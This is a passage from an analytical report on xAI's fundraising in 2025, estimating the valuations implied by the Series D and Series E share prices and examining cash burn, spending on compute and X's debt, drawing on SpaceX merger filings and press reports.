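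SpaceX's $2 billion is poor evidence of xAI's value because Musk controlled both companies. The other $4.39 billion is much better evidence. It bought only about 4% of XAI Holdings, though it was almost 15 times the size of the $300 million staff share sale launched in June and, unlike the money from that sale, went to the company.

### What the price implied about the valuation

Neither Morgan Stanley nor SpaceX published a valuation for the Series D round, but the share price allows an estimate. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract under which it bought XAI Holdings, lists every class of the company's shares on 30 January 2026. Leaving out Series E, which the company sold later at a higher price, there were 2.94 billion shares. Options, share awards and warrants already granted would add another 114 million. The post-money valuation is then roughly:

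3.05 billion shares × $36.56 ≈ $112 billion

The answer depends on how many of the 322 million shares XAI Holdings had reserved for staff are included. The company had not yet granted most of them.

| Shares counted | Number, with Series D | Post-money valuation | Pre-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued shares only | 2.94 billion | $107 billion | $101 billion |
| Also options, awards and warrants already granted | 3.05 billion | $112 billion | $105 billion |
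| Also the rest of the staff reserve | 3.26 billion | $119 billion | $113 billion |

The last row counts the whole staff reserve, as investors in private companies often do when they set a price. On that basis, the pre-money valuation is $112.8 billion, almost exactly the $113 billion of the merger, so XAI Holdings appears to have sold Series D at the merger price. A share award that the company gave Musk in November 2025 supports this. It had twelve valuation milestones, from $213 billion to $1,313 billion. If the milestones were evenly spaced, they were $100 billion apart, and the starting point was $113 billion.

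These figures are estimates. The share counts date from about seven months after Morgan Stanley's announcement, and XAI Holdings may have issued shares to staff, cancelled some or enlarged the reserve in the meantime. An error of 50 million shares would change the valuation by $1.8 billion. The calculation also applies the price of preferred stock to common stock, which lacks the same protection if the company is sold at a low price, so it probably overstates what the whole company would have sold for.

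A pre-money valuation of $120 billion, the level mentioned in April, would require a larger error, because XAI Holdings would have needed about 3.28 billion shares before the sale, some 200 million more than the highest count. But if the April figure was post-money, a sale at the merger price would fit it too. The Series D price is therefore compatible with the April report, although the amount sold was less than a third of the target.

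### From $200 billion in the press to Series E

Musk denied Bloomberg Government's July report of another $10 billion round. Two months later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that xAI had completed the round, citing a person familiar with the deal who said it had raised more than $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation. The investors included Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority and Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding. A second source said the company also wanted $3.5 billion of debt to expand its data centres.

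The September report of a $10 billion raise was almost certainly premature, although Sacra lists the raise as completed. XAI Holdings sold only two series of preferred stock in 2025, Series D at $36.56 a share and Series E at $75.46. The reported valuation of $200 billion implies a price of about $61 to $66 a share, depending on how much of the staff reserve is counted, and neither series sold at that price. SpaceX also dates the Series E purchase agreement to 19 December, three months after the report. Investors may well have promised $10 billion in September, but the terms had not been settled, and the final price was higher.

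On 8 October the target doubled to $20 billion as Nvidia, which makes the chips xAI uses, and other backers increased the round, according to Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025). Part of the money was to go, as equity and debt, into a separate company that would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2, its largest data centre site. On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had completed a $20 billion round. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) lists Nvidia, Valor, the Qatar Investment Authority, Fidelity and Cisco's investment arm among the investors. xAI did not disclose how much of the money was debt.

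By 31 December, XAI Holdings had sold 179.2 million Series E shares for $13.5 billion. By 30 January it had sold a total of 254.2 million for $19.2 billion, and investors had committed to buy another 35.1 million for $2.65 billion. Series E therefore totalled $21.8 billion, enough to account for the announced $20 billion without any debt.

xAI also raised money through a chip rental, in addition to the equity it sold. On 12 October, four days after the report about Nvidia, an xAI subsidiary agreed to lease computing hardware from Valor, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director. Valor is probably behind the separate company that Bloomberg's sources described. The subsidiary sold the hardware and rented it back, receiving cash immediately in return for $7.0 billion of payments over the life of the lease. SpaceX treats the arrangement as a loan, with $4.5 billion still owed at the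 end of 2025.

At $75.46 a share, XAI Holdings had a pre-money valuation of about $230 billion and a post-money valuation of about $252 billion, which counts the committed shares and staff awards already granted. The share price had slightly more than doubled since Series D. SpaceX used the same share price when it bought the company in February, so the purchase price was about $250 billion. Musk was again on both sides of that deal, but outside investors had paid the same price weeks before.

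The one price between the two rounds comes from SpaceX, which also bought 11.8 million common shares of xAI from an existing shareholder during 2025 for $600 million, or about $51 each. That implies a valuation of around $155 billion on the middle share count. SpaceX does not give the date, and common stock usually sells for less than preferred, so this is only a rough guide to how the price moved between the rounds.

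Musk also had a personal reason to want a high valuation. His November award entitled him to shares worth 1% of the company for each valuation milestone it reached, provided that the company also raised at least $2 billion from investors. The first milestone was $213 billion, so he stood to gain about $2 billion in shares if the Series E valuation reached it. Investors paid the Series E price in cash, so his incentive does not make that price false. Musk earned the shares for the first milestone before SpaceX cancelled the award in March 2026 and replaced it with another.

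### How much XAI Holdings raised by the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, XAI Holdings had raised $19.9 billion from Series D and Series E together, almost exactly the $20 billion target reported in April. The staff share sale reported in June was never meant to fund the company, so The Deep Dive's *xAI Scales Back from $20B Fundraising to $300M Share Sale* was misleading in presenting it as a 98% reduction from that target.

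About two thirds of the $19.9 billion came from Series E, whose higher share price greatly reduced the dilution of existing shareholders. Raising the full amount at the Series D price would have taken 545 million new shares and given the buyers about 16% of the company. XAI Holdings instead issued 354 million shares, or about 11%. However, the delay in raising equity meant the company had to borrow $5 billion at around 12% in the meantime.

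### Cash burn

SpaceX reports what xAI and X together earned and spent as its "AI segment". Those figures are enough to test Bloomberg's report in June that xAI was burning through $1 billion a month, which Musk called nonsense. Nobody can trace the proceeds of a particular share sale to a particular purchase, because the money all goes into the same accounts.

The operating loss alone is a poor measure of cash burn. It includes depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over several years, and the value of shares given to staff, neither of which uses cash at the time. It also leaves out most spending on new equipment. The table therefore removes depreciation, amortisation and share-based pay from the loss and adds capital spending.

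| AI segment | Operating loss | Loss without depreciation, amortisation and share-based pay | Capital spending | Cash burn per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.6 billion | None (profit of $0.1 billion) | $5.6 billion | $0.5 billion |
| January to March 2025 | $0.9 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | $6.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $12.7 billion | $1.2 billion |
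| January to March 2026 | $2.5 billion | $0.6 billion | $7.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

The segment's spending supports Bloomberg's figure. It was already burning about $0.9 billion a month in early 2025, before interest, and averaged $1.3 billion a month for the rest of the year. These numbers are rough because they exclude changes in unpaid bills. They also include X, whereas Bloomberg's figure was for xAI. But X needed little new equipment, and without its advertising revenue the burn might have been higher.

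In July, Musk said xAI had "plenty of capital." Between April and December, the segment used $11.8 billion before interest, slightly more than the $11.4 billion raised from the June debt and all of Series D. Without the cash it already had and the money from Valor, xAI would have run short before the end of the year.

Much of the Series E money was probably still unspent at the end of December. The purchase agreement was less than two weeks old, and the combined cash of SpaceX, xAI and X had risen by $13.4 billion over the year, to $24.7 billion, though some of that increase may have come from SpaceX's other businesses. xAI needed the money by early 2026, because spending $2.8 billion a month would use up $20 billion in about seven months.

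### Computers, power and X's debt

Most of the cash went on computers. The servers and networking equipment owned by SpaceX, xAI and X had cost $6.9 billion at the end of 2024 and $22.7 billion a year later. Data centre infrastructure rose from $0.2 billion to $3.0 billion. SpaceX does not divide these totals by business, but the AI segment accounts for most of the group's capital spending. The increase is also far larger than its rockets or satellites would explain.

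The two increases add up to $18.5 billion, well above the $12.7 billion that the AI segment paid for all its equipment and buildings in 2025. One reason is that the whole group's unpaid bills for equipment and buildings grew from $2.5 billion to $7.1 billion. Some of the money raised in January 2026 therefore probably paid for machines that had already arrived.

Electricity was a smaller expense. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla, Musk's car company, up from $191 million in 2024. Nearly all of this was for large batteries called Megapacks. xAI also put $86 million into a joint venture with Solaris, an energy equipment company, to supply a data centre campus with off-grid power.

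The segment's research and development expenses also rose, from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025, while its revenue grew only 22%, to $3.2 billion. The June term loans could help cover such running costs, since Davis Polk lists working capital among their purposes.

XAI Holdings did not use the money to pay down X's debt, the one purpose a source had mentioned in April. X owed $12.56 billion at the end of 2024 and $12.50 billion at the end of 2025. The $67 million difference is the minimum X had to repay on its 2022 term loan, at 0.25% of the original amount each quarter. X also had to pay about $1.3 billion a year in interest until SpaceX refinanced the debt in March 2026, and some of the new money may have gone towards those payments.
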